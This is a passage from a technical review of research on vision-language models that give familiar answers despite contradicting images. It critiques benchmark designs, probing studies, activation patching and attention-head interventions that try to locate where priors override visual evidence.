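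The wording of a question may also hint at the answer. One multiple-choice question in CDH-Bench asks what is unusual about the hands in an image. That wording gives the model a clue to the sixth finger in the counterfactual image, and it makes little sense for the factual image, where the expected answer is that both hands have five fingers.

The clearest sign of yes-bias is that a model answers "yes" more often than "yes" is correct. Guan and colleagues report this difference, along with the share of wrong answers that were "yes", which should be near half for a model with no preference. Zero scores are another sign. LLaVA-1.5 7B passed none of the items at the first two stages of VLind-Bench, although random guessing would pass a quarter of them. It probably gave the same reply to every statement.

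Asking the same question about both images in a pair does not remove linguistic bias. Chen and colleagues argue that it does, using questions such as "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?" But the correct answer is "yes" for the original image and "no" for the counterfactual one, so a habit of saying "yes" widens the gap between the two scores and a habit of saying "no" narrows it. Chen and colleagues suggest that a habit of saying "no" may be why Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher on the counterfactual images. Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions because of such habits.

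LLaVA-OneVision 72B scored only 1.67% on the counterfactual images in ViLP because it often wrote a detailed analysis when the scoring accepted only a single word. It also scored only 3.00% on the images where the familiar answer was correct. Without that second score, the first would look like an extreme case of following familiar answers.

Items about subjects a model does not know can make it look better than it is, because it has no familiar answer that could override the evidence. A text-only query can identify these items. LLaVA-1.5 13B passed the knowledge check in VLind-Bench on only 59.9% of the items, so the other 40% or so are of little use for measuring its priors.

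**Ambiguous images.** The most direct sign that an image is ambiguous is that people disagree about it. Another sign is that otherwise good models do very badly on one category. GPT-4o's overall score on VLind-Bench was 89.8%, but its final score on items about weight was 61.0%. For OmniLMM 12B, a strong open model at the time, those scores were 81.4% and zero. Lee and colleagues think the models lack a robust concept of weight. But one item claims that a jellybean is heavier than a digital piano, and it's not obvious how a picture could show that.

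The questions may also be flawed. PhD pairs the description "Books in a swimming pool" with the question "Is there water in a swimming pool?", for which the expected answer is "no". That answer is correct only if the pool in the picture is empty.

A scoring program can introduce errors by misreading responses. Cambrian-8B scored 8.67% on the leading version of ViLP, largely because 62% of its responses broke the one-word rule. After checking those responses by hand, Luo and colleagues put its accuracy at 47.92%.

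Using a model to read the responses carries a different risk if the prompt includes the correct answer. When a CounterCount response contains several numbers, Alzahrani and colleagues ask the tested model which one was its final answer, and their prompt includes the correct count. This could make the model more likely to pick the correct number when the response was unclear. Leaving the correct count out of the prompt would remove the risk, and checking a sample by hand would show whether including it had affected the scores.

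## Checking that the model could see the evidence

The bias rate can't show whether a model that gives a five-legged dog four legs let the familiar answer override what it saw or just missed the fifth leg. Four checks help, and a tester can run them in order of effort:

1. Ask about the decisive detail alone.
2. Remove the familiar context and repeat the original question.
3. Add or remove the subject's name.
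4. Train a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to read the detail from the model's internal activations.

The first three only require sending the model pictures and questions. The fourth requires an open model.

### Asking about the detail alone

Fang and colleagues' yes-or-no questions about the beach picture test whether the model could see the evidence. For a leg count, a tester could crop the picture to the extra leg and ask the model what it shows. VLMBias includes no such question, but two of its experiments are similar.

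In the first test, Vo and colleagues showed five models the original and altered pictures of each animal side by side and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. The numbers always differed, but the models answered "no" for only 11.76% of the pairs. Vo and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the bias, but the result is equally consistent with the models not detecting the extra leg. A habit of saying "yes" could also explain it.

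In the second, they gave two models a four-legged and a five-legged example, described the labels as verified, and added a hint that the test animal had an unusual number of legs. The bias rate of o4-mini fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%. It mostly stopped answering "four" but still rarely gave the right number, which suggests that it could not count these legs reliably. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%, so it may have been able to see the extra leg all along. However, "five" was correct for 68 of the 91 animals, and a model could have copied that number from the example.

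The near-zero scores on the VLMBias animals are therefore weaker evidence of overrides than they first appear, at least for o4-mini.

### Removing the familiar context

If recognising the subject triggers the familiar answer, hiding the subject should improve accuracy. Vo and colleagues cropped the animals to their legs, cut the logos out of their surroundings, and redrew the flags, boards and other abstract pictures without the familiar setting. Average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the bias rate fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. All five models improved, by 12 to 26 percentage points.

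Correct answers replaced only about half of the lost familiar answers. Other errors replaced the rest, rising from 7.25% to 26.74% of all answers, so the models often miscounted even without the familiar context. Cropping also makes the legs fill more of the picture, so some of the gain may come from the legs being easier to see rather than from a weaker association.

Alzahrani and colleagues instead kept the counted parts sharp and at their original size and blurred everything else, including the rest of the subject. Averaged over 16 models, accuracy on counterfactual images rose by 4.3 points and the bias rate fell by 4.8. This smaller gain is also hard to interpret, because the shape of a blurred feather may still be enough to suggest a bird, and a single sharp region marks where to look. Applying the same blur to objects with no usual number of parts would show how much of the gain comes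 from that cue.

### Adding the subject's name

Vo and colleagues also wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", in a strip above each picture, without changing the picture. Average accuracy fell by 4.49 points, to 12.56%. The drops ranged from 2.67 points for GPT-4.1 to 6.56 for o4-mini. A strip with an unrelated word would show whether any added text has this effect.

Adding the subject's name to the question, for example by changing "the left shoe" to "the left Nike shoe", had a similar result. The average accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini fell from 18.42% to 13.67%, and their bias rate rose by 5.32 points. Just over half of the drop in accuracy came from the chess pieces, where o4-mini fell from 44.10% to 15.62%. Accuracy also fell by 2.83 points on the invented patterned grids, so familiar associations cannot account for the whole drop.

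Naming the animals made no difference to accuracy, but accuracy was only 0.09%, so it could hardly have fallen. Names also made little difference to the CounterCount scores, which could have changed more.

### The VLMBias probe

To test whether information about the extra leg survives the vision encoder, Vo and colleagues trained probes on LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model that was not among the five in the main test. It combines the SigLIP vision encoder with a language backbone of 0.5 billion parameters. The researchers trained the probes to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals using 5,598 images and tested them on 696 others. They repeated the experiment with images cropped to the legs and with drawings of four or five rectangles. Random guessing would be correct half the time.

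| Source of the answer | Full animal picture | Cropped to the legs | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder's output | 95.26% | 95.98% | 99.42% |
| Probe after the connector | 91.24% | 93.39% | 98.41% |
| Probe on the backbone's last layer | 89.08% | 95.40% | 100.00% |
| The model's own answer | 49.71% | 41.95% | 65.52% |

On the full pictures, the model answered "four" 99.43% of the time, although the probe could tell the two kinds of animal apart. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides that evidence with memorised knowledge.

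The results for rectangles and cropped animals cast doubt on the second half of that conclusion. There is no familiar answer for how many rectangles a drawing contains, yet the model was right only 65.52% of the time, while the probes recovered the number almost perfectly. Probes can therefore be much more accurate than the model's answers even when no familiar answer overrides the evidence. Cropping the animals lowered the bias rate to 78.30%, but accuracy fell too, so this model apparently counts badly whether or not it recognises the animal.

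The 95.26% is also weaker evidence for the first half than it appears. The five-legged animals are edited pictures of four-legged ones, so a probe could learn to recognise traces of the editing.

### Did the association come from text or from images?

A model is trained on many sentences about dogs, but also on thousands of pictures of four-legged dogs. Vo and colleagues attribute the familiar answers largely to text and cite the written names as confirmation. Alzahrani and colleagues found that removing the names did no harm, and conclude that the knowledge cannot come from language alone and must come from the visual side.

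Both arguments infer the source of an association from what triggers it, but the source and the trigger can differ. For example, a picture of a dog may call up a fact the model learned from text, and the word "Adidas" may call up a pattern it learned from captioned photographs of shoes.

The probe also does not show that the failure comes from text. If its result is sound, the failure happens after the vision encoder, but multimodal training usually changes the backbone too, and that training may include images of four-legged dogs paired with questions about them.

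Testing the original backbone before any multimodal training would show whether text alone was enough to teach it the familiar answer, but not how much the pictures added later. A direct test could use an invented animal. One copy of a model would read that the animal has six legs, another would only see pictures of it with six legs, and both would then count the legs in a picture of it with seven. None of these studies includes such an experiment, so for now the term "linguistic prior" should not be taken to mean that the model learned the association from text.

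### Parts removed from photographs

As with the removals in CounterCount, simple oversight cannot explain why a model reports a missing part. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) made 452 edited images from 175 photographs of ordinary objects by removing one essential part at a time, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout. They then named the part and asked the model whether it was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

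Three annotators who did not know which images were edited answered correctly for 97.6% of the edited ones. The researchers had sent back images that at least two annotators got wrong, so this is a favourable estimate of human performance. The researchers tested nine models in October 2026. The second-to-last column gives the share of correct second answers, which each model gave after receiving a simulated report that an object detector had not found the part.

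| Model | "Clearly visible" | "Hard to see" | "Not visible" (correct) | Correct after the report | Originals correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20.6% | 9.3% | 70.1% | 76.3% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 26.5% | 13.1% | 60.4% | 76.3% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 23.5% | 22.3% | 54.2% | 61.5% | 98.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.2% | 16.8% | 50.0% | 63.7% | 94.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35.6% | 17.5% | 46.9% | 62.6% | 99.8% |
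| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 34.3% | 19.5% | 46.2% | 61.9% | 97.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.2% | 4.6% | 45.1% | 75.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39.2% | 18.1% | 42.7% | 59.7% | 99.1% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 57.1% | 3.3% | 39.6% | 57.7% | 96.2% |

On average, the models reported the missing part as visible about half the time. All nine were wrong about the same 73 images and right about another 72.

The high scores on the originals don't by themselves show that the model could see the part in question. "Visible" is the right answer for every original, so a model that always answered "visible" would score 100%. Asking about a part that the object never has, such as a chimney on a bicycle, would measure this bias.

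A second test partly addresses this. Luo, Guo and colleagues asked five of the models to list every part they could see, using a prompt that didn't name any parts. The models still listed the removed part for 20% to 49% of the edited images, which a habit of agreeing with the question cannot explain.

The detector report helped every model, but each still made between 44% and 85% of its initial errors. The researchers sent the report only with edited images, where it was true. Some of the gain may therefore come from models following the report, and testing them with false reports about original images would show how much.

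The open model Qwen3-VL-8B did worse than the other nine models, recognising that a part was missing in 29.4% of the edited images. Luo, Guo and colleagues trained a probe at each layer of its backbone to distinguish edited images from originals, using the activations at the last token of the prompt. They kept all versions of each photograph together in either the training or the test data, so the probe could not succeed by memorising the scene.

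They scored the probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen edited image above a randomly chosen original. Guessing gives 0.5. The score was 0.50 before the first layer, 0.87 after it, and between 0.89 and 0.94 from the second layer to the last.

However, the researchers warn that the probe may detect the editing rather than the missing part. A generative editor made 64% of the edits, and most edited copies had a different resolution from their originals. In a further check, a probe given only the activations for a box far from the missing part scored 0.734, about the same as the 0.727 for a probe given the activations for the place where the part had been. This seriously weakens the result as evidence that the model registered the absence. A better control would edit another area of the photograph to the same extent and leave the part in place.

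The model's own answers are more informative. When it had to answer without reasoning first, it gave "not visible" an average probability of 0.42 for edited images and 0.09 for originals. These probabilities separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.817. Nobody had trained the model to report editing traces as missing parts, so some information about the absence probably reached the output, though often too weakly to change the answer.

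### Why readable information may go unused

A probe learns from labelled examples to find one particular difference in the activations. The model's later layers weren't trained specifically to find that difference, and may ignore it or give it little weight. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is available, but not that the model uses it. A probe can also fail when the information is present, because a simple classifier may be unable to extract it.

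It is more useful to compare the counterfactual images that a model gets right with those it gets wrong. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for ten open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using 493 images of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. The study's probes had an AUROC above 0.86 a tenth of the way through every model and above 0.99 by the middle. The probes' confidence differed by less than 0.03 between images where the model favoured the visible colour and images where it favoured the usual one.

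If the models had failed because they saw the images poorly, the probes should have done worse on these failures. This is the strongest evidence here that models can have the right colour available and still answer with the familiar one. However, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may partly reflect features that accompany the colour change, and probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test.

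The researchers tested whether the models use this information by inserting activations from a run with the ordinary image into a run with the altered one. In nine models, this switched 60% to 84% of the answers from the visible colour to the usual one. The answers therefore depend on the image information in those activations, although the swap replaced all of that information, not just the colour.

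In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models fail to use visual evidence they have encoded from ordinary photographs. They asked two open models for the colour, material or shape of an object and used probes to test whether the models' activations encoded both the object and the correct attribute. The probes found both in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6 7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL 7B's.

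To allow for mistakes by the probe, they also ran it on copies in which noise partly hid the object. If the evidence really is missing, the probe should find nothing at least as often as it does on these noisy copies. That assumption gives a minimum for the share of errors in which the evidence was present:

minimum share = 1 − P(nothing found in the original) / P(nothing found in the noisy copy)

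Both probabilities refer to images that the model got wrong. For LLaVA, the probe found nothing in 15.6% of the originals. The published minimum of 77.5% implies that it found nothing in about 69% of the noisy copies. The minimum for Qwen was 61.0%.

Most of these errors may not be overrides. The photographs contain more than 17 objects on average, and the researchers gave the probe the location of the relevant one. A model that reported the colour of the wrong car would count as failing to use the evidence. In ordinary photographs, a probe may also infer an object's usual colour from the kind of object it is, predicting "yellow" from activations that represent a banana, regardless of what the encoder registered about its colour. Testing the probe on counterfactual images would rule that out.

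### Evidence for misleading visual signals

In *When Visual Signals Mislead* (August 2026), Zhang, Zhan and Wang reached the opposite conclusion using photographs from the same collection. They asked three small open models questions such as "Is the jacket leather?" and studied the 10,791 cases in which the correct answer was "no". For each question, they subtracted the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes", once with the photograph and once with a plain grey image. They call the difference with the photograph the visual signal and the difference with the grey image the language prior.

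The "visual signal" had a correlation of 0.755 to 0.835 with wrong "yes" answers, and the prior only 0.066 to 0.177. This signal is the model's final preference after it has received both the picture and the question. The model answers "yes" when the signal is positive, and the sign matched the answer in all 10,791 cases. The high correlation therefore largely follows from how the signal is defined, and the signal could include a linguistic prior, so these figures are not strong evidence that images rather than words cause attribute errors.

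The same circularity affects another result. In 278 cases, the prior favoured "yes" and the visual signal favoured "no", and the models never wrongly said "yes". They could not have, because a visual signal that favours "no" means the model answers "no". Subtracting the prior from the visual signal would give a better, though still rough, estimate of what the photograph contributed.

The comparison between words is more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues calculated each attribute word's average prior, which reflects how likely the words alone made a "yes", and the share of questions about it that the model wrongly answered "yes". The correlation was 0.42 for 49 colour words, so the model tended to wrongly report a colour when the words alone made "yes" more likely. For material words, the correlation was only 0.03.

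For rubber, paper and leather, the models leaned towards "no" or had no preference when shown the grey image, but often wrongly answered "yes" when shown the photograph. Qwen2.5-VL 3B did so in 44.4%, 41.9% and 26.0% of cases, respectively. If the words favour "no" and the picture changes the answer to a wrong "yes", the picture is the more likely cause. These errors therefore do not meet the first condition for an override.

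Using a grey image may make the prior look lower than it is, because a model may say "no" to a question about a jacket when the image contains no jacket. Black, white and random-noise images gave similar results, with correlations above 0.90, but they don't rule out this problem because they contain no jacket either. Results from questions asked without any image agreed with the grey-image results for only two of the three models.

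Some errors came from the labels. The rate of wrong answers about steel was 45.5%, but 18 of the 20 objects that Qwen supposedly mistook for steel did look metallic. Excluding the mislabelled cases lowered the rate for steel to 4.5% and did not change the rates for rubber, paper and leather.

The results are also closer to those of the probe studies than the title suggests. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on layer 28 of Qwen's 36 layers, and using it lowered the rate of wrong "yes" answers about materials by 10.8 points. Some correct information about the material was therefore available late in the model, even though the final answer did not reflect it. A model can fail to use evidence for reasons other than a familiar phrase or pairing.

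The yes-or-no questions test something different from counterfactual images. A picture of a purple banana conflicts with a strong familiar answer, but a picture of a denim jacket may not when the question is about leather, because denim jackets are as ordinary as leather ones. Materials such as paper and cardboard can also be hard to tell apart in a photograph, whereas a good counterfactual image shows the decisive detail clearly. And because the correct answer was "no" in every case in the main analysis, a general tendency to answer "yes" would add to the errors.

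The study gives testers a good reason not to treat every wrong attribute as an override, especially when the attribute is a material. It provides much less evidence about what happens when a clear image contradicts a strong familiar answer. Researchers could use the photographs to learn more about this by selecting the cases in which the question names the usual attribute but the object lacks it, such as "Is the banana yellow?" for a green banana, and recalculating the correlations.

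## Finding where the familiar answer wins inside the model

Probes by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggest that a model can represent the right colour internally and still give the usual one. Researchers have also tried to find the layers and components where the usual answer becomes stronger than the right one. This work needs open models because it involves reading or changing a model's internal activity while it answers.

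### Reading and changing a model's activity

A language backbone is a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. In most designs, every layer holds a list of numbers, called activations, for each token of the prompt, including the visual tokens. *Attention heads* copy information from one token to another, and a small network called an MLP then processes each token separately. The model produces its answer from the activations at the last token of the prompt, so information from the image has to reach that token to affect the answer.

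| Method | What the researcher does | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Early decoding (the "logit lens") | Applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, which gives a provisional answer | Correlation: when an answer becomes readable |
| Measuring attention | Records how much weight the last token gives to part of the image | Correlation |
| Activation patching | Copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another | Cause: whether those activations can change the answer |
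| Ablation | Switches a component off by setting its output to zero or to its average | Cause: whether the answer depends on that component |
| Steering | Adds a vector to the activations, often the average difference between two kinds of prompt | Cause: whether this push changes the answer, though the model may not normally work this way |
| Attention reweighting | Raises or lowers the weight on chosen parts of the image | Cause, with the same limit as steering |

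Early decoding can also miss an answer, because training fits the output step only to the last layer. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) tested how well a reading taken three quarters of the way through a model predicted its final choice. The AUROC was 0.93 for InstructBLIP and Gemma 3 but 0.57 for Qwen2.5-VL, little better than guessing.

### Visual CounterFact and steering

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) created Visual CounterFact, a set of altered images that several later studies reuse. For the colour images, they used a survey of human participants and estimates from GPT-4o to choose objects with a well-known colour, then found a photograph of each on a white background. They picked each object's new colour from the five common colours that LLaVA-NeXT rated least likely for it, avoiding close pairs such as red and orange. They then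 outlined the object with a segmentation program and changed its hue, keeping its texture and shading.

The counterfactual size images pair objects whose real sizes differ at least tenfold and reverse the difference, for example by making a fly larger than a strawberry. Both objects stand on the same line so that the larger one does not just look closer. The set has 575 counterfactual images for colour and 877 for size, each with a factual version.

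The researchers showed these images to three models with about 7 billion parameters and asked two kinds of question. Some were about the picture ("What color is this strawberry?"), and others were about general knowledge ("What color are most strawberries?"). On the counterfactual images, the models answered 82–84% of the "this" questions about colour correctly. Their accuracy on the "most" questions fell from 84–87% with factual images to 38–47% with counterfactual ones. The main problem here was that the models often reported the visible colour when asked for the usual one, which is the reverse of a familiar pairing overriding the evidence.

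Decoding LLaVA-NeXT's intermediate layers on "most" questions showed the usual colour gaining probability in the middle and late layers before the visible colour overtook it near the end. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that models begin with memorised knowledge and shift to the image later, but the evidence for a late shift is strongest for LLaVA-NeXT on "most" questions. The more probable colour switched between layers in 58% of the colour items for LLaVA-NeXT, but in only 25% for Qwen2-VL and 11% for Janus-Pro. On "this" questions, LLaVA-NeXT already favoured the visible colour by the middle layers.

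The researchers built a steering vector by subtracting the average activations for "most" questions from those for "this" questions about the same counterfactual images. Adding the vector at the last token, over several middle or late layers, changed 92.5% of the familiar colour answers and 74.6% of the familiar size answers to the visible ones. Steering in the opposite direction worked for about 53% of colour answers and 42% of size answers.

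These percentages are probably weak evidence about whether the vector can correct overrides. The models rarely answered a "this" question with the usual colour, and most of their errors on those questions were near misses such as gold for orange. The familiar answers that the vector changed must therefore have come mainly from "most" questions, for which they were correct. Making a model say that most strawberries are blue shows that the vector can control which source the model uses, but not that it would help a model that calls a purple banana yellow.

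### Why the visible answer usually wins in these experiments

The models tested on VLMBias were right about only 2% of the altered animals, while those tested on Visual CounterFact correctly named more than 80% of the altered colours. The gap is probably partly due to how much of the picture contradicts the familiar answer. A blue strawberry is blue all over and stands alone on a white background, whereas a fifth leg is a small addition to four similar ones, and the model has to count them.

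Vankadaru and DuTell's experiments support this explanation. They tested eleven open models on strange pictures from the WHOOPS collection, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. For each model, they kept only the pictures for which it preferred the familiar answer without the image. With the image, the models preferred the visible answer in 64% to 82% of cases.

The researchers then altered the object that contradicted the familiar answer. In ten of the eleven models, turning it grey reduced the preference for the visible answer more than turning the rest of the picture grey did. Shrinking the object to half its size also reduced the preference in all four models tested. Restoring only this object in a fully blurred picture raised the visible answer's success rate by 10 to 35 percentage points, but sharpening it in a clear picture did not help.

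A clearer image and a weaker prior each made the visible answer more likely in ten of the models, but together they explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in which answer won. It is unclear how well findings about colours and conspicuous objects apply to counting, where the familiar answer wins far more often.

### Switching off the heads behind the familiar answer

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, looked for the attention heads that determine which answer wins. They used 469 recoloured objects from Visual CounterFact and five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. For each picture they asked about the object's colour "here" and about its colour "usually", then copied the activations of one head at a time from one run into the other. Their restoration score measures how far this moves the result:

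R = (Δpatched − Δtarget) / (Δsource − Δtarget)

Δ is the model's score for the usual colour minus its score for the visible one. The source run supplies the copied activations, and the target run receives them. Suppose Δ is 2 for the "usually" question and −3 for the "here" question. If copying a head's activations from the "here" run lowers Δ in the "usually" run from 2 to 1, then R is (1 − 2) / (−3 − 2), or 0.2, which means that head accounts for a fifth of the difference between the two runs.

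Lietzow and colleagues selected heads whose combined score was more than two standard deviations from the average. This picked out between 2.5% and 4.8% of the heads, mostly in the second half of the network, which they present as evidence that a sparse circuit supplies prior knowledge. But the share is small largely because of the cut-off. In a normal distribution, 4.6% of values lie that far from the average, so the method would select a few percent of heads in almost any model. The share also includes "suppressing" heads, which work against the copied answer and had much weaker effects when disabled.

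Lietzow and colleagues found evidence that the remaining "promoting" heads matter. They set the output of all these heads to zero at the last token and counted how many answers changed.

| Model | Promoting heads | "Usually" answers changed | "Here" answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 9 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
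| PaliGemma 10B | 12 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Switching off at most about two dozen heads therefore removed most of the familiar answers but few of those that matched the image. The researchers conclude that a model answers from the image by default and needs these heads to answer from prior knowledge.

The difference is large, but the experiment included no cases where a model ignored the evidence and answered wrongly. The "usually" question asks for the familiar colour, so that answer was correct, and the researchers analysed only pictures for which a model had answered both questions correctly. Disabling the heads made the models fail to recall the familiar colour when asked for it, but the experiment didn't test whether this would also stop them from calling a purple banana yellow when asked about the picture. To test that, researchers could disable the same heads on pictures where the model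 had wrongly given the familiar colour.

Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may also respond partly to the word "usually". When they kept the question fixed and varied the picture instead, they found a strongly overlapping set of heads. Disabling this second set changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of the visible answers, so in some models the visible answer also depended noticeably on a few heads.

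The pattern held on a small sample from WHOOPS, with 17 to 33 pictures per model. Disabling the heads changed 38% to 59% of the familiar answers and 4% to 14% of the visible ones. The difference was statistically significant in four of the five models.

### How the visible evidence reaches the answer

Vankadaru and DuTell looked for heads that instead favor the visible answer. In each model, they chose the 20 heads that added most to that answer's score and replaced their outputs with the average. In ten of the eleven models, this reversed between 4% and 25% of the answers that had matched the image, while disabling random heads reversed at most 6.5%. In Gemma 3, replacing the chosen heads' outputs reversed only 1.8%.

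In the nine models tested, tripling these heads' deviation from their average output corrected 12% to 33% of the errors in which the model had given the familiar answer. But on ViLP, the gain was larger than with random heads in only five of the nine models, and the change also made too many correct answers wrong. Removing the image's influence is apparently much easier than restoring it.

These results are compatible with those of Lietzow and colleagues, because the two studies selected attention heads with different functions. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found both kinds in the upper layers, some that strengthen the image's answer and others that strengthen the familiar one. Changing these heads could shift answers in either direction.

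To find out at which layers the visual evidence reaches the last token, Vankadaru and DuTell ran each model on a colour picture and replaced some of its activations with those from a greyscale copy. In the early layers, this reduced support for the visible answer only when they replaced the image tokens' activations. In the late layers, it did so mainly when they replaced the last token's. The shift happened between 53% and 74% of the way through the models.

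In the nine models compared, the familiar answer emerged at about the same depth whether the picture agreed with it or contradicted it. Vankadaru and DuTell infer that the familiar answer wins through the model's ordinary process for reading images, not through a separate mechanism for handling conflicts.

The timing may also explain a result from Nooralahzadeh and colleagues. When they swapped in activations from an ordinary picture at every token, most answers changed. Swapping only the image tokens produced most of that effect, but swapping only the last token changed at most 1% of answers. They conclude that visual information is spread over many tokens. But they chose the layer for the swap using early decoding, in which the visible answer took the lead, on average, 42% of the way through LLaVA-1.5. Vankadaru and DuTell place the changeover in that model at 58%. The decisive evidence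 may not have reached the last token by the layer where the swap was made, and later layers could still get it from the untouched image tokens.

The layer where an answer becomes readable is therefore not necessarily the layer that produces it. Steering results also suggest this. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues steered InternVL2 at the layer where the visible answer became the leading answer, accuracy improved by at most 0.3 percentage points. At the third layer, the same methods improved it by 3.4 and 3.8 points, and the 3.8-point gain was the largest in the study.

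### The dispute over attention

The familiar answer may win because the model pays too little attention to the decisive part of the picture. Alzahrani and colleagues measured how much attention the last token gave to the counted parts in CounterCount's counterfactual images. This attention was 35.2% higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 19.6% higher in Gemma 3 4B.

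This is a correlation, and the type of edit could explain some of it. Models gave the familiar count more often when a part had been removed, and removing a part leaves less to attend to. Comparing correct and incorrect answers separately for additions and removals would show whether the difference remains.

The researchers also changed the attention directly. A head gives every token a score, and an exponential function turns the scores into shares that add up to one. They altered the scores of the image tokens as follows:

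- for tokens showing the counted parts: new score = old score + log α
- for all other image tokens: new score = old score + log β

With α = 3 and β = 1, the weight on the counted parts triples before the shares are recalculated. If those parts had 10% of a head's attention, their share rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. With β = 0, the rest of the picture gets none of the head's attention.

Alzahrani and colleagues tried 12 settings on 14 open models, changing the 5% to 10% of attention heads that already focused most on the marked region. With the best setting for each model, counterfactual accuracy rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points and the bias rate fell by 4.0. They describe this as an upper-bound diagnostic. Picking the best of 12 settings usually produces some gain by chance, and the method relies on humans to mark the relevant region. Even with these advantages, the gain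 was small compared with the 42-point gap between factual and counterfactual accuracy.

Other work finds that models can attend to the evidence and still answer incorrectly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) used photographs in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. Deeper layers gave more attention to the marked regions than to the rest of the picture, whether the answer was right or wrong. This is compatible with CounterCount, which compares correct with incorrect answers rather than one region of a picture with another. A model can attend more to the legs than to the background whether its answer is right or wrong, and still attend less to the legs when the answer is wrong.

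Results from interventions fit less well with the view that attention is the main problem. *InCue* (2026) describes a method that moves a model's attention towards the relevant part of a picture while it answers. Even with this method, the model sometimes still assumes that fire hydrants are red and tablecloths white. In other failures, the correct answer gained support, but the initial gap was too large for it to overtake the wrong answer. Vankadaru and DuTell tested three LLaVA models on ordinary photographs that contradicted the models' text-only answers, and found that steering attention left accuracy essentially unchanged. But most of those text-only answers were a default "yes" or "no", so this result is weaker evidence about familiar pairings.

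In FaithC4, Qwen3-VL-4B attended more to scrambled words than to the originals, although it sometimes restored the originals. The heads that Lietzow and colleagues identified in PaliGemma gave the image about the same amount of attention for "here" and "usually" questions. The information at the tokens they attended to did change, so measuring attention alone would have missed the difference.

Attention to particular parts of the picture may still matter. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) gave two models 16 worked examples before the question. Their attention moved away from image regions that suggest the usual answer and towards those that show the correct one. Because such a shift does not by itself establish a cause, the study also masked the regions that suggest the usual answer, which weakened the prior's influence. This fits the CounterCount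 result, where blurring the rest of the subject reduced the bias rate.

On balance, low attention looks like one contributor to the failure, and correcting it repairs only a minority of the errors.

### Is perception to blame?

*Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two explanations. In a perception failure, the visual detail has degraded by the time the model forms its answer. In a utilisation failure, the detail is still there, but the model does not use it reliably.

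To separate them, the researchers tried to redraw pictures from the internal activity of three small models. They passed the last-layer activations of the image tokens to an image generator. They had trained the generator's decoder and its link to the model only on ordinary photographs, so the training data included no five-legged animals. The test pictures were the altered animals from VLMBias, on which all three models scored close to zero.

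Two annotators then counted the legs in the redrawn animals and found the altered number in 93.4% of the pictures for Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 97.8% for both Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E2B. If the generator had filled in what animals normally look like, the extra leg should have disappeared. Its survival is strong evidence that the detail is not lost on its way through the model. Traces of image editing are a less plausible explanation for this result than for a probe's, because the generator had to draw the leg itself.

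The result does not show that the models had counted the legs, because a generator can redraw a fifth leg patch by patch without any information that the total is five. Li and colleagues conclude that the failures arise in the use of visual evidence, but that covers two different problems. "Four" may have overridden a correct count, or the model may never have counted the visible legs. Even after a hint, o4-mini rarely gave the right count, which suggests that the second problem does occur.

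For colour, which Nooralahzadeh and colleagues probed, the case is stronger, because there is nothing to count.

*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) argues on different grounds that the errors are not failures of perception. It sampled up to eight answers per question from three models on CDH-Bench. The chance of getting at least one correct answer was 15 to 22 percentage points higher with eight samples than with one, which the paper takes as evidence that the models had access to the right information. But repeated guessing also raises this chance. A model that picked at random from four options would be right at least once in eight tries about 90% of the time, compared with 25% for a single try.

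Programs that read words in photographs make a similar mistake. *Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?* (2026) found that they tend to turn an unfamiliar string of letters into a similar English word from their training data, rather than into random characters. It attributes this to the decoder, the part that writes out the letters, which corresponds roughly to the language backbone of a larger model.

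Li and colleagues also point out that degraded vision cannot explain errors in which a model follows the image instead of its prior knowledge. When they showed a model a watermelon with a red rind and told it to ignore the image, it still gave the rind's usual colour as red. Models were unreliable at following instructions to use either the image or their prior knowledge, though fine-tuning on the task helped. By patching the fine-tuned versions of six models, the researchers traced the choice between image and prior knowledge to a narrow group of layers, whose depth varied with the model's design.

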